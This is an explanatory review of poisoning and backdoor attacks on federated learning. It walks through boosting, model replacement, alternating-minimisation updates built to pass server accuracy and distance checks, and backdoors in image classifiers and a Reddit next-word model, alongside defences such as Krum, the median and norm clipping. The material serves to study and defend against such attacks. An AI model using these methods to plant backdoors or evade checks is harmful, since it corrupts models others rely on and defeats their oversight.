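# Poisoning threats to federated learning: what attack analyses show and what they leave for defence design

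## How federated learning works and where it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Google researchers proposed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). The photos people take and the messages they type would make good training material, but much of this material is private, including typed passwords, and there is a great deal of it. The data therefore stay on the phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model and returns only the resulting changes, which a central computer merges. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank, a Chinese bank, as working examples.

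The participants need not trust one another. They may be strangers with Android phones or banks competing for the same customers. In a poisoning attack, one or more participants use their role in training to corrupt the model the others will rely on.

### One round of training

The participants are the clients, the organiser's computer is the server, and the model they train together is the global model. For present purposes a model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training consists of adjusting them. This happens in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template for a round that runs roughly as follows:

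1. The server selects some clients. Among phones it might take only those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that the owner notices nothing.
2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data, typically by stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples.
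4. Each client sends back its update: the parameters it ended with minus the parameters it started from.
5. The server combines the updates by a formula, the aggregation rule, and adds the result to the global model. Then the next round begins.

Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical phone application has a population of one million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

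With the usual aggregation rule, a weighted average, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, write the last step as

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ αᵢ δᵢ

Here w(t) is the list of global parameters at the start of round t, and w(t+1) is the list at the start of the next. Σ is the sum over all clients i in the round. δᵢ is the update from client i, and αᵢ is that client's weight, equal to lᵢ/l, where lᵢ is the number of training examples the client holds and l is the total for all clients in the round. The weights sum to 1, so a client with 300 of 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.3. This is the Federated Averaging algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe as the most widely used.

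All clients download the same model at the start of every round because averaging the parameters of neural networks that started from different points can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues tested this on two recognisers of handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average of the two was a bad model when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either recogniser.

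Federated learning is designed to keep data on the clients' machines. Training also runs there, so the server sees neither the data nor the training. Each client sends the server an update, which is a list of numbers, and nothing in the list proves that the client used a real dataset or ran the prescribed program. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but not any individual update.

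### Where an attacker can get in

Along this path there are four places to interfere: the local data, the training software, the update on its way out, and the server.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a client's local data, while the client's software runs as intended. For example, someone might type the same false phrase into their phone every evening, hoping the keyboard will suggest it to strangers.

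Model poisoning is tampering with the training software or with the update it produces. For example, a modified keyboard app could ignore what its owner types and send the server numbers that the attacker made up. Tampering with either one has much the same effect, because the attacker decides what the server receives.

A corrupt server could change the global model however it liked, without such tricks. Avent and colleagues set this case aside because methods for detecting a dishonest server look much the same in federated learning as in an ordinary data centre. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes a reliable server. The rest of this discussion also assumes an honest server and considers only dishonest clients.

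Poisoned data also end up as an update, so a defence that can cope with any update can cope with poisoned data. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning, but knew of no formal statement to that effect. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate why it might be with the function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data will make an honest client compute a gradient of 50, but a model poisoner can submit 50 directly.

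To gain that freedom, a model poisoner must break into the device and get past its operating system's protections, while a data poisoner only has to feed the device poisoned data. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore expect data poisoners to control many more clients. Because the weaker method may involve more clients, comparing the two client for client does not settle which is the greater danger.

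### What the attacker wants

A targeted attack makes the model misclassify inputs that the attacker has chosen. In Bhagoji and colleagues' main example, the attacker wants the model to label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The error comes from the model's training, not from any change to the picture.

A backdoor makes the model err on any input with a certain feature and behave normally otherwise. Avent and colleagues use the example of a model that labels green cars as birds. The feature may be a small mark that the attacker adds to an image, and someone must then add it to every image meant to trigger the backdoor. A feature that occurs naturally, such as the green paint, causes errors without any further action by the attacker.

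An untargeted attack lowers accuracy in general, as when a phone keyboard's suggestions get worse for everyone who uses it.

Usage varies between papers. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as two names for one class, while Shejwalkar and colleagues separate them. The classes also overlap. For example, an attack that spoils the model for everyone except a small group of clients is untargeted by intention but looks much like a targeted one.

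An attacker's goal affects whether anyone notices the attack. Before a new model goes live, engineers usually check it by hand, try it on a share of devices and release it in stages, so they should catch a wrecked model before it reaches most users. A backdoored model can pass these checks because it behaves well on everything the engineers think to try. A modest untargeted attack may also pass because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a provider whose model reaches about 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%.

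A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. Two of the papers already mentioned make very different assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues consider Byzantine clients, a term from distributed computing for participants that may send anything, whether through malice or fault. These clients know the aggregation rule and every other client's update, and can conspire. Bhagoji and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a single client and cannot see the other clients' updates. A defence that holds under one set of assumptions may well fail under the other.

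### Combining five updates

Suppose five clients of equal weight train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.1, and an attacker sends 9.0. The server does not know who is dishonest but assumes that at most one client is. The last column of the table gives the results the attacker could cause by sending a number other than 9.0.

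| Aggregation rule | What the server does | Result | Range open to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all five | 2.68 | Any number |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and the lowest, averages the other three | About 1.17 | 1.0 to about 1.17 |
| Norm clipping at 2 | Cuts 9.0 down to 2.0, then averages all five | 1.28 | 0.48 to 1.28 |
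| Krum | Picks the update closest to its two nearest neighbours | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The mean offers no protection against poisoning, because a single client can move it to any value. Suppose there are five clients and the attacker wants the mean to be −1. If the attacker knows that the other four updates add up to 4.4, it sends 5 × (−1) − 4.4, or −9.4. Blanchard and colleagues show that the same attack works against every weighted average with fixed, non-zero weights, so giving clients different weights does not help unless the server knows whom to exclude.

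Rules that try to limit the effect of dishonest or faulty clients are called robust aggregation. The median and the trimmed mean are among the oldest in distributed learning. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) still uses essentially the same definitions. In a model with many parameters, the server applies them to each parameter separately, so the combined update may be one that no client sent. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines the trimmed mean as the average of the values left after removing a fraction β from the top and the same fraction from the bottom. In the example, β is one fifth. The protection depends on the choice of β. If the client that sent 1.4 were a second attacker and also sent 9.0, trimming one value at each end would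 leave 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, with a mean of 3.7.

Norm clipping limits the overall length of each client's update. The server computes the length (the square root of the sum of the squares of the update's entries) and compares it with a limit τ. If the update is longer than τ, the server multiplies every entry by τ divided by the length, which reduces the length to τ and keeps the direction the same. Clipping doesn't exclude any clients. It limits how much one client can change the model in one round, but an attacker who returns in later rounds can change it further.

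Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one client's update and discards the rest. With n clients, of which the server assumes f to be dishonest, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. Here n is 5 and f is 1, so each score uses the two closest neighbours. The update 1.0 is 0.1 away from both 0.9 and 1.1, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The score of 9.0 is about 120.

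Krum counts only the distances to an update's nearest neighbours because two attackers can defeat a rule that counts the distances to all the others. Suppose they add updates of 101 and 21 to the four honest ones. The 101 pulls the centre of the group away from the honest updates and close to 21. The squared distances from 21 to the other five updates total about 7,984, against more than 10,300 for any honest update, so a rule that counted every distance would choose 21. Krum, with f set to 2, again counts only the two nearest neighbours and picks 1.0.

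All of these rules look better than they are when each update is a single number. Even one of the small networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters. With that many, an update can be an ordinary distance from the others and still concentrate its whole deviation on the few parameters that matter to the attacker.

### Who the clients are, and how much they differ

In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones and other personal devices, and there can be thousands to billions of them. Cross-silo federated learning has at most about a hundred clients, which are organisations such as hospitals or banks.

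A single client usually has far more influence on the model in the cross-silo setting than in the cross-device one. If ten hospitals with equally large datasets train a model together, each has a weight of 0.1 and takes part in every round. If the server draws 1,000 phones per round from a population of a million, each phone takes part once in a thousand rounds on average, with a weight of about 0.001 when it does. Avent and colleagues note that an attacker with one client may therefore be insignificant in the cross-device setting but have an enormous impact in the cross-silo one. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) nevertheless considers poisoning less of a worry among organisations, because an attacker is less likely to get control of an organisation than of somebody's phone. Both claims can be true, since a dishonest client may be less likely in the cross-silo setting but able to do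 more damage there.

Clients also differ in their data. Dealing out all the training examples at random would give every client a representative sample of the whole, and the data would be IID, short for independent and identically distributed. Real clients' data are mostly non-IID. People write the same word with different slants and strokes. Kangaroos appear almost only in photos from Australia or from zoos. Parked cars are covered in snow in winter in some places but not others. Two people may label the same sentence differently, and some clients have far more data than others.

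How data is distributed across clients affects poisoning because most robust aggregation works by discounting unusual updates. With IID data, honest updates lie close together and a poisoned one tends to stand out. Bhagoji and colleagues chose IID data for their experiments to make the attacker's task harder. With non-IID data, honest updates spread out, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the skew. The 1.4 in the example might come from an honest client with uncommon but valid data. Krum excludes it, and the trimmed mean drops an honest client's 0.9 along with the attacker's 9.0.

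The loss in accuracy can be large even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with non-IID data spread over 1,000 clients. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum, which keeps one client's update per round, reached only 46.9%. The median reached 84.2%, and the trimmed mean and norm clipping did as well as averaging.

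## The 2019 experiments with one malicious client

Krum and the median reduce accuracy, which might be acceptable if they kept attackers out. Bhagoji and colleagues tested both rules, along with plain averaging, in a paper for the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning. The attacker is a single client that wants one sandal labelled as a sneaker. They also asked whether a server could catch this client by inspecting each update, and then designed attacks to get past the inspection.

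### The attacker and the test bed

The malicious client acts alone and has its own share of the training data, the inputs it wants the model to get wrong, and the global model it receives in each round it joins.

The attacker wants the global model to give the chosen input the wrong label and otherwise to perform well enough to pass the organiser's tests. The number of chosen inputs that get the attacker's label measures the first goal directly, but it changes in jumps, so it doesn't show how to adjust the model during training. The attacker therefore minimises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. For one input, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's label. If the model gives "sneaker" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, and at 0.99 it is about 0.01. Bhagoji and colleagues call this probability the model's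 confidence and report most of their results as confidences.

The experiments used two datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes in ten classes. A three-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, reaches 91.7% accuracy on it when one computer holds all the data. The Adult Census dataset contains records about people, which a simpler network sorts into two classes with 84.8% accuracy.

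The smaller setting has ten clients, all of which take part in every round, for at most 40 rounds. The larger setting has 100 clients, and the server picks ten at random each round, for at most 50 rounds. Training ends early if the global model reaches 91% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST or 84% on the census data. In both settings the attacker is one of ten participants in any round it joins, but in the larger one it can expect to be picked only about five times in 50 rounds.

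### Boosting

Averaging dilutes whatever one client sends. Suppose the model has one parameter and ten clients of equal weight. Nine honest clients each send +0.2. The attacker has found that moving the parameter by −1 would make the model classify the sandal as a sneaker, so it sends −1. The average is (1.8 − 1)/10, or +0.08, so the parameter still moves in the honest clients' direction.

If the attacker multiplies its update by ten and sends −10, the average becomes (1.8 − 10)/10, or −0.82. This technique, called boosting, multiplies the malicious update by 1/α to cancel the weight α that the server applies to it. The result falls 0.18 short of −1 because this simple version of the attack does not correct for the honest clients' updates.

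The malicious client trained its copy of the model for five steps on the sandal with the label "sneaker", multiplied the resulting update by ten and sent it. From the fourth round, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with a confidence of 0.99. Its accuracy on other pictures still rose to a good level.

An attacker could also account for the dilution during training, by searching for an update that has the desired effect after the server divides it by ten. In a longer technical report that accompanies the conference paper, this method achieved the goal in only 4 of 10 rounds, although in theory it should work as well as multiplying the update directly. It needed about 2,000 training steps per round, which took about four times as long as an honest client's training, and a server might drop a client that is always late.

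Model replacement, a backdoor method from the same period, also relies on boosting, but the attacker multiplies the client's whole update and waits until the global model has nearly finished training. Bhagoji and colleagues wanted an attack that works from the first rounds.

### Two checks the server could make

A boosted update is easy to detect if the server inspects updates individually. Standard federated learning does not include this inspection, and secure aggregation would prevent it, but the experiments assume a server that makes two checks.

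For the accuracy check, the server needs validation data, which are labelled examples it has set aside for testing. It adds one client's update, at full strength, to the current global model and measures the accuracy of the result. Then it does the same with the updates of all the other clients combined. If the first model is less accurate than the second by more than a set margin, the server flags the client. (The inequality printed in the paper has its sign the wrong way round, but the text beside it is clear.)

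Boosting makes the attacker's update almost certain to fail the server's accuracy check. In the one-parameter example, the server would test each honest client's model with the parameter at +0.2 and the attacker's with it at −10, ten times as far as the attacker wanted to move it. On Fashion-MNIST, the model built from the plain attack's update never came within 10 percentage points of the global model's accuracy.

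In the distance check, the server tests whether an update is about as far from the others as they are from one another. Suppose the distances between honest updates range from 2 to 3, and the attacker's distances to them range from 6 to 7. The server compares the attacker's largest distance with the smallest honest one, a gap of 5, and the attacker's smallest with the largest honest one, a gap of 3. It flags the client if the larger gap exceeds a limit. If the attacker's distances also ranged from 2 to 3, the larger gap would be 1.

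The plain attack also stood out on distance, because the attacker's distances kept shrinking through training while the honest clients' stayed roughly constant. The attacker's update also had many more entries at or near zero and a narrower spread than an honest client's. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that a server making these checks could detect the plain attack in every round.

### Hiding from both checks

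Their answer was to put the checks into the attacker's own training. The malicious client now looks for the update δ that minimises a sum of three terms:

λ · L(chosen inputs, wanted labels) + L(own data, true labels) + ρ · ‖δ − δ̄‖

L is the training loss. The first term is the attack, with λ as the boosting factor. The second is the loss an honest client would minimise, and it keeps the client's model accurate enough to pass the accuracy check. The third is the distance between the malicious update and δ̄, the combined contribution of all the other clients in the previous round, and it keeps the update close to δ̄. On Fashion-MNIST, λ was 10 and ρ was 0.0001.

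The attacker can't see the honest updates but can work out δ̄ afterwards. In the example, the global parameter moved by −0.82. The attacker knows that its own boosted update accounted for −1, so the other nine together must have contributed +0.18.

With this combined objective, the global model still mislabelled the sandal, and the malicious update passed the accuracy check, set at a margin of 10 points, in 10 of 15 rounds. The malicious update was about as far from the honest updates as they were from one another, and its entries had a similar spread to theirs.

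The remaining five rounds led to a further version of the attack. When all three terms are in one sum, every training step is a compromise between fooling the model and looking honest. Alternating minimisation puts these two aims in separate steps. The client first takes a step that lowers the loss on the sandal and multiplies that step by λ. It then takes ten steps that lower the other two terms, the honest loss and the distance. After ten such cycles, it sends the result. Bhagoji and colleagues found that taking more steps for concealment than for the attack hid the update better, and the model still gave the sandal the wrong label.

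This version got past both checks in almost every round. The malicious client's model was about as accurate as the global one, and its distances overlapped with the honest clients' throughout. The attack was slower, however. According to the paper's text, it succeeded with high confidence from the second round, but one of the paper's tables gives a confidence of only 0.17 in that round and 0.88 two rounds later.

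The table comes from a test of whether the attacker does better by predicting what the other clients will contribute. The attacker makes the crude prediction that they will contribute the same as last time. In the one-parameter example, it starts training from +0.18 instead of zero, finds that it has to move by −1.18, and sends −11.8, which makes the average exactly −1.

| Round | Plain attack | Plain attack with prediction | Alternating minimisation | Alternating minimisation with prediction |
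|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 |

The figures are the global model's confidence in the wrong label. With prediction, the slower attack takes about one round less. These figures appear in both the conference paper and the longer report, which also describes a variant where the attacker trained first and then subtracted the predicted contribution from the finished update. With a single parameter this also gives −11.8, but in a neural network the result of training depends on the starting point, and the variant made the attack less successful and disrupted the global model's training.

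### Krum and the median

The results so far assume a server that averages client updates. Krum instead adopts a single client's update, and it requires at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f Byzantine ones. Ten clients are enough to tolerate three attackers, so a single malicious client should have been well within Krum's limits.

Bhagoji and colleagues ran alternating minimisation against Krum with a boosting factor of 2, which was enough because Krum doesn't average the update it picks with the others. Krum picked the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds, compared with about four expected from random selection. The global model learned the wrong label but still performed well on other images, because the malicious client had also trained on correctly labelled data.

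They blame Krum's reliance on absolute distances. An idealised example shows how this can favour an attacker. Suppose each honest update differs from the honest average by independent random variation with a squared length of 1. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2, but the squared distance from each to the average is only 1. With ten clients and f set to 1, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. An attacker whose update equals the average scores 7, while an honest client scores 13 (1 for the attacker and 2 for each of six honest neighbours). The attacker can even add a deviation in an unrelated direction and keep the lowest score, as long as that deviation is shorter than an honest client's random variation. A real attacker has to guess the average from the previous round, which is why its objective includes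 a distance term.

Krum picked the plain attack's update even more often, in 34 of 40 rounds, but the attack ruined the global model. When Krum adopts an update from a client that has trained only on one mislabelled sandal, the other clients contribute nothing in that round. The plain attack failed as a targeted attack because any organiser would notice the damage, though it would have suited an attacker who only wanted to do damage.

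A huge value moves the median no more than a moderately large one, so boosting is pointless, and Bhagoji and colleagues did not use it. Their unboosted attack gave the global model a confidence of nearly 0.9 in the wrong label in 11 of 14 rounds. The model otherwise performed well, which they attribute to the median's use of information from every client. They do not explain in detail why the attack succeeds. A plausible reason is that one client can always shift the median slightly, from one middle value to the next, and these small shifts can add up in a network with many parameters.

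Alternating minimisation did not work against the median, a result that is in an appendix of the longer report but deserves more attention. The plain attack did beat the median, but neither version of the paper shows that it would also pass the accuracy check without boosting. A server that combined the median with the accuracy check may therefore have stopped every attack in the paper, though neither version reports a test of that combination.

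Later experiments with the median were also less alarming. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, followed the 2019 set-up on Fashion-MNIST, with 100 clients and ten per round, and tested the median and the trimmed mean with one to five malicious clients in the rounds under attack. They start from the view that such rules work in most ordinary settings, and the sharp failure they report came when five of the ten clients in a round were malicious, which left no honest majority. Differences between the attacks may explain the contrast. Sun and colleagues' malicious clients mixed honest training with the attack and attacked only in certain rounds, while the 2019 attacker trained only on the sandal and sent its update every time.

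The experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues refute the practical claim that an organiser who switches from averaging to Krum or the median has dealt with poisoning. They do not contradict the proofs behind the two rules, which show that training will arrive at a good model, because a good model can still mislabel one sandal. Bhagoji and colleagues also point out that the proofs rest on conditions that neural networks do not meet.

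### Mislabelled data and pictures of decisions

Bhagoji and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could succeed just by adding mislabelled examples to its data. They gave the malicious client up to 1,000 copies of the sandal image labelled "sneaker", either identical or with a little random noise in each pixel, and had it train and report its update honestly. The global model still classified the sandal correctly. By contrast, according to earlier work they cite, around 50 poisoned examples can be enough when a model trains on one computer.

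The reason is again that the server diluted this client's update by averaging it with nine honest ones. Boosting the update did not make the method work, because it also magnified everything the client had learned from its ordinary data, which damaged the global model. Alternating minimisation avoids this damage by boosting only the step that trains the model towards the wrong label.

Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that model poisoning is much more effective than data poisoning in federated learning. Their evidence supports this for one malicious client targeting one image. They provide little evidence about attacks that use many clients with poisoned data or have other goals, which later studies examined.

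The researchers also looked at whether someone studying the finished model would notice anything wrong. They used a suite of interpretability methods, which are meant to show why a network gave its answer, for example by colouring the pixels that counted most towards it. They applied these methods to two global models, one trained by honest clients only and the other with the malicious client among them. For the same test picture, the first model answered "sandal" and the second "sneaker", but the images produced to explain the two answers looked almost the same.

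They take this as a sign of how fragile such methods are. The comparison was made by eye on very few pictures, so we can't use it to estimate how often an inspector would miss a poisoned model. It does show that an explanation can look normal when the answer is wrong. An inspector would also have to know which picture to examine, and the attacker has no reason to reveal it.

### Where the attack was weaker

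Several less impressive results appear in the conference paper's supplement rather than its main text, and also in the longer report. On the census data, the plain attack made the global model give the wrong answer with high confidence, but cut its accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. An organiser who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice the drop. Alternating minimisation kept accuracy at 84%, but confidence in the wrong answer was lower, at about 0.7.

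The result was similar when the attacker wanted ten wrong answers instead of one. The plain attack produced them but reduced the model's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, and alternating minimisation restored most of the lost accuracy. An attacker that wants more wrong answers therefore depends more on this slower method.

With 100 clients, the attack was less consistent. Only honest clients took part in many rounds, and in some of those the global model did not predict the attacker's chosen label. The plain attack had still succeeded by the end of training. Alternating minimisation also succeeded but was less stealthy, because each client now held a tenth as much data, so the malicious client had less data for learning honest behaviour.

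Sun and colleagues found that planted errors lasted longer, staying in the global model for a number of rounds after the attackers had stopped. They explain this by how honest training acts on the change an attack leaves in the parameters. Each honest step multiplies the remaining change in a given direction by roughly 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step, and h is the curvature of the honest client's loss in that direction, meaning how quickly its slope changes. If η is 0.01 and h is 10, the factor is 0.9, and fifty steps leave about half a per cent of the change. If h is zero, the factor is 1 and the change stays.

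In the attacks that worked, the change left in the model lay almost entirely in directions where the honest clients' loss had no curvature. The server can't identify these directions because they depend on the clients' data, so Sun and colleagues moved the defence to the honest clients. During training, these clients add random noise to the parameters where curvature seems to be close to zero. The effect of an attack then disappeared within one round with IID data and within five with non-IID data, with little loss of accuracy. An attacker who rarely takes part can therefore still do harm, and an organiser can't count on honest training to undo it.

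### How far one client in ten can take the argument

One successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a defence is sufficient, even though the networks were small and the main experiments concerned a single image of a sandal. These limits matter a good deal, however, for estimating how likely such an attack is to succeed against a real system.

The attacker's share of clients is the largest obstacle to applying the results elsewhere. A setup with one attacker among ten clients resembles a group of ten hospitals much more than a population of phones. In a round with 1,000 equally weighted phones, the attacker would have to multiply its update by 1,000, and even a generous limit on the length of updates (clipping) would then shrink it. In the one-parameter example with ten clients, clipping at 1 turns the attacker's −10 back into −1 and the average back into +0.08. Bhagoji and colleagues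 did not test clipping, which later became a subject of dispute. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that simple defences are highly effective against realistic attackers in production systems, though their evidence concerns untargeted attacks.

The attacker also needs information that a phone would rarely have. It must know its own weight in the average to choose the boosting factor, and it must know how the honest clients have recently updated the model to imitate them. A client that takes part in every round has this second piece of information from the previous round. One that takes part once in a thousand rounds would have to rely on an average over all the rounds since its last one, during which the model may have changed a great deal.

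*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning in federated learning, also lists IID data among the assumptions of alternating minimisation. It describes the attack's target as an input with an embedded trigger, but the 2019 experiments used unmodified pictures. Bhagoji and colleagues chose IID data to make the attack harder, but IID data also help the attacker. The malicious client's own examples are a fair sample of everyone's, so training on them shows it what an honest update looks like and how its model will perform on the server's validation data. With non-IID data, its examples would be a poorer guide to both, although its malicious update would also be harder to detect.

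The two checks are the least useful part of the design for a defender. Bhagoji and colleagues introduced them as hurdles for the attack, and they are reasonable for that purpose. To use them as a defence, an organiser would have to know how often they flag honest clients. The paper mentions that too tight a margin would flag honest clients, but it reports no false-alarm rate for either check and doesn't give the limit for the distance check. Ten points may be a comfortable margin when every client holds a fair sample of the data. But a client whose pictures were nearly all sandals could send an honest update that, taken alone, made the model much worse at recognising shirts, and the server might flag it in every round.

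The stealthy attack passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, but the paper does not say what the global model would have learned if the server had rejected the updates from the other five. Ten rounds might have been enough. If the wrong label fades, as it sometimes did with 100 clients, the outcome could depend on the order of the accepted and rejected rounds.

The paper leaves to future work the development of better detection with guarantees against this kind of attacker. It suggests comparing the distributions of the clients' parameters. Building such a detector first requires measuring how much those distributions differ between honest clients with non-IID data, which experiments on IID data cannot show.

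## Backdoor experiments and the dispute over norm clipping

In the sandal experiments, the malicious client sent updates round after round, and the server never clipped them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that a single round can be enough to plant a backdoor. A group based mostly at Google replied that norm clipping largely stops this attack, and several later experiments test how far that claim holds.

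### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the server's step as

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G(t))

G(t) is the global model in round t, and Lᵢ − G(t) is client i's update. The sum covers the clients selected for the round, n is the total number of clients in the system, and η is a server setting that controls how far the model moves.

The attacker trains a backdoored model X and wants the server to end the round with exactly that model. To achieve this, the attacker would have to send (n/η)(X − G(t)) minus the sum of the honest updates. It cannot see those updates, so it leaves them out and sends (n/η)(X − G(t)). The factor n/η cancels the server's η/n, so the new global model is X plus the honest clients' contribution.

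This leftover contribution explains why the attack works best near convergence, when the model has almost stopped improving. In the earlier one-parameter example, honest updates adding up to 1.8 kept the boosted update of −10 from moving the parameter all the way to −1. Late in training, the model has learned what the clients' data have in common, and the remaining updates point in different directions. If they add up to only 0.1, the same boosted update moves the parameter by −0.99. Smaller combined updates in the following rounds also do less to overwrite the backdoor.

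The 2019 attacker multiplies only the part of its update that comes from training towards the wrong label, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker mixes backdoor examples with correctly labelled ones in every batch and multiplies the entire update. It also trains at a lower learning rate than the honest clients, which keeps its backdoored model close to the current global model. Because the backdoored model is also a good model, the global model loses no accuracy when it is replaced.

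Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that boosting only the malicious part of an update causes the model to lose the backdoor, so the attacker must take part in every round to maintain it. This claim seems too strong, because in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment with 100 clients, the plain attack had succeeded by the end of training even though the attacker missed most rounds.

### What one update achieved

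The first task used CIFAR-10 photographs, spread unevenly over 100 clients, with ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a vertically striped wall. The second task was next-word prediction on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, each treated as a client, with 100 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks.

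One malicious client in one round raised the attack success rate, the share of triggering inputs that get the attacker's answer, to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the ordinary task. The success rate then declined at a speed that depended on the backdoor. Even a weak backdoor, which used the common trigger "like driving" and the uncommon ending "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds. The backdoor for green cars was less effective than the one for striped walls, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that this is because the honest clients' pictures were more like the green cars. The image results rest on few original pictures, however. CIFAR-10 contains only 12 to 30 of each kind, and the tests used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three.

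An attacker who controls more clients has more chances to take part in training. On the image task, the attack with 1% of clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On the word task, controlling 0.01% of clients, or about eight, gave an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The paper is inconsistent about how many data-poisoning clients would be needed to match this, giving 400 in the introduction but 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, in the results.

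Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried clipping with added noise, in rounds of 1,000 clients. Their attacker knew the clipping limit, because the server sends it to every client, and scaled its updates only up to that limit. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in the round. Limits tight enough or noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also made the model much worse at predicting words.

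In the same paper, changing the trigger from "pasta from Astoria is" to "pasta from Astoria tastes" halved the norm of the malicious update, from 53.3 to 26.7. "Tastes" is nearly 800 times rarer than "is" in the Reddit data. A backdoor on unusual inputs therefore needs a smaller change to the model, and clipping removes less of it.

### The case for clipping

Fifty malicious phones among 1,000 is a lot. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, asked what happens with fewer, and when honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. (The lead author is Ziteng Sun, and the group is not the one behind *FL-WBC*.)

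In the one-parameter example, clipping at 0.5 reduces the attacker's update from −10 to −0.5 and does not change the honest updates, so the average goes from −0.82 to (1.8 − 0.5)/10, or +0.13. With clipping, the attacker would need to control at least three of the ten clients to make the average negative.

The experiments used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each. Each person was a client, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by a chosen group of people, 30 in most tests, as 1s, but did not need it to misclassify anyone else's 7s. Malicious clients made up either 3.3% of the total, an average of one per round, or 0.33%, an average of one every ten rounds.

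Sun and colleagues tested a strong attacker that knew the clipping limit and trained by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly pulls the model back within a set distance of its starting point. To stay within a limit of 3, the attacker kept the norm of its update to at most 0.1 before multiplying the update by about 30. The limit hardly affected honest updates, since about 90% of them had norms below 2 in most rounds.

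With an attacker in every round, a norm limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor, but adding a little random noise to each parameter, less than a system would normally add to protect its clients' privacy, helped suppress it. The attacks were also weaker when malicious clients made up less than 1% of the total.

These results show that a defence requiring little computation can stop the known attacks on ordinary inputs. But it is sensitive to the norm limit, working at 3 and failing at 5, and Sun and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the limit in advance. They also say that their attacker may not be the strongest possible, since an attacker could craft its update directly for the limit or plan over several rounds.

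Clipping is also hard to combine with secure aggregation. The server cannot measure individual updates, so clients would have to prove cryptographically that theirs are within the norm limit. Sun and colleagues describe doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

### Rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, responded with a different kind of backdoor that uses edge cases, which are inputs that look easy to classify but are very unlikely to appear in anyone's data. Formally, every input x in the attacker's set satisfies P(x) ≤ p for some small p > 0. They tested the attack on five tasks.

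| Data | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated label |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
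| Reddit posts | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | A disparaging next word |

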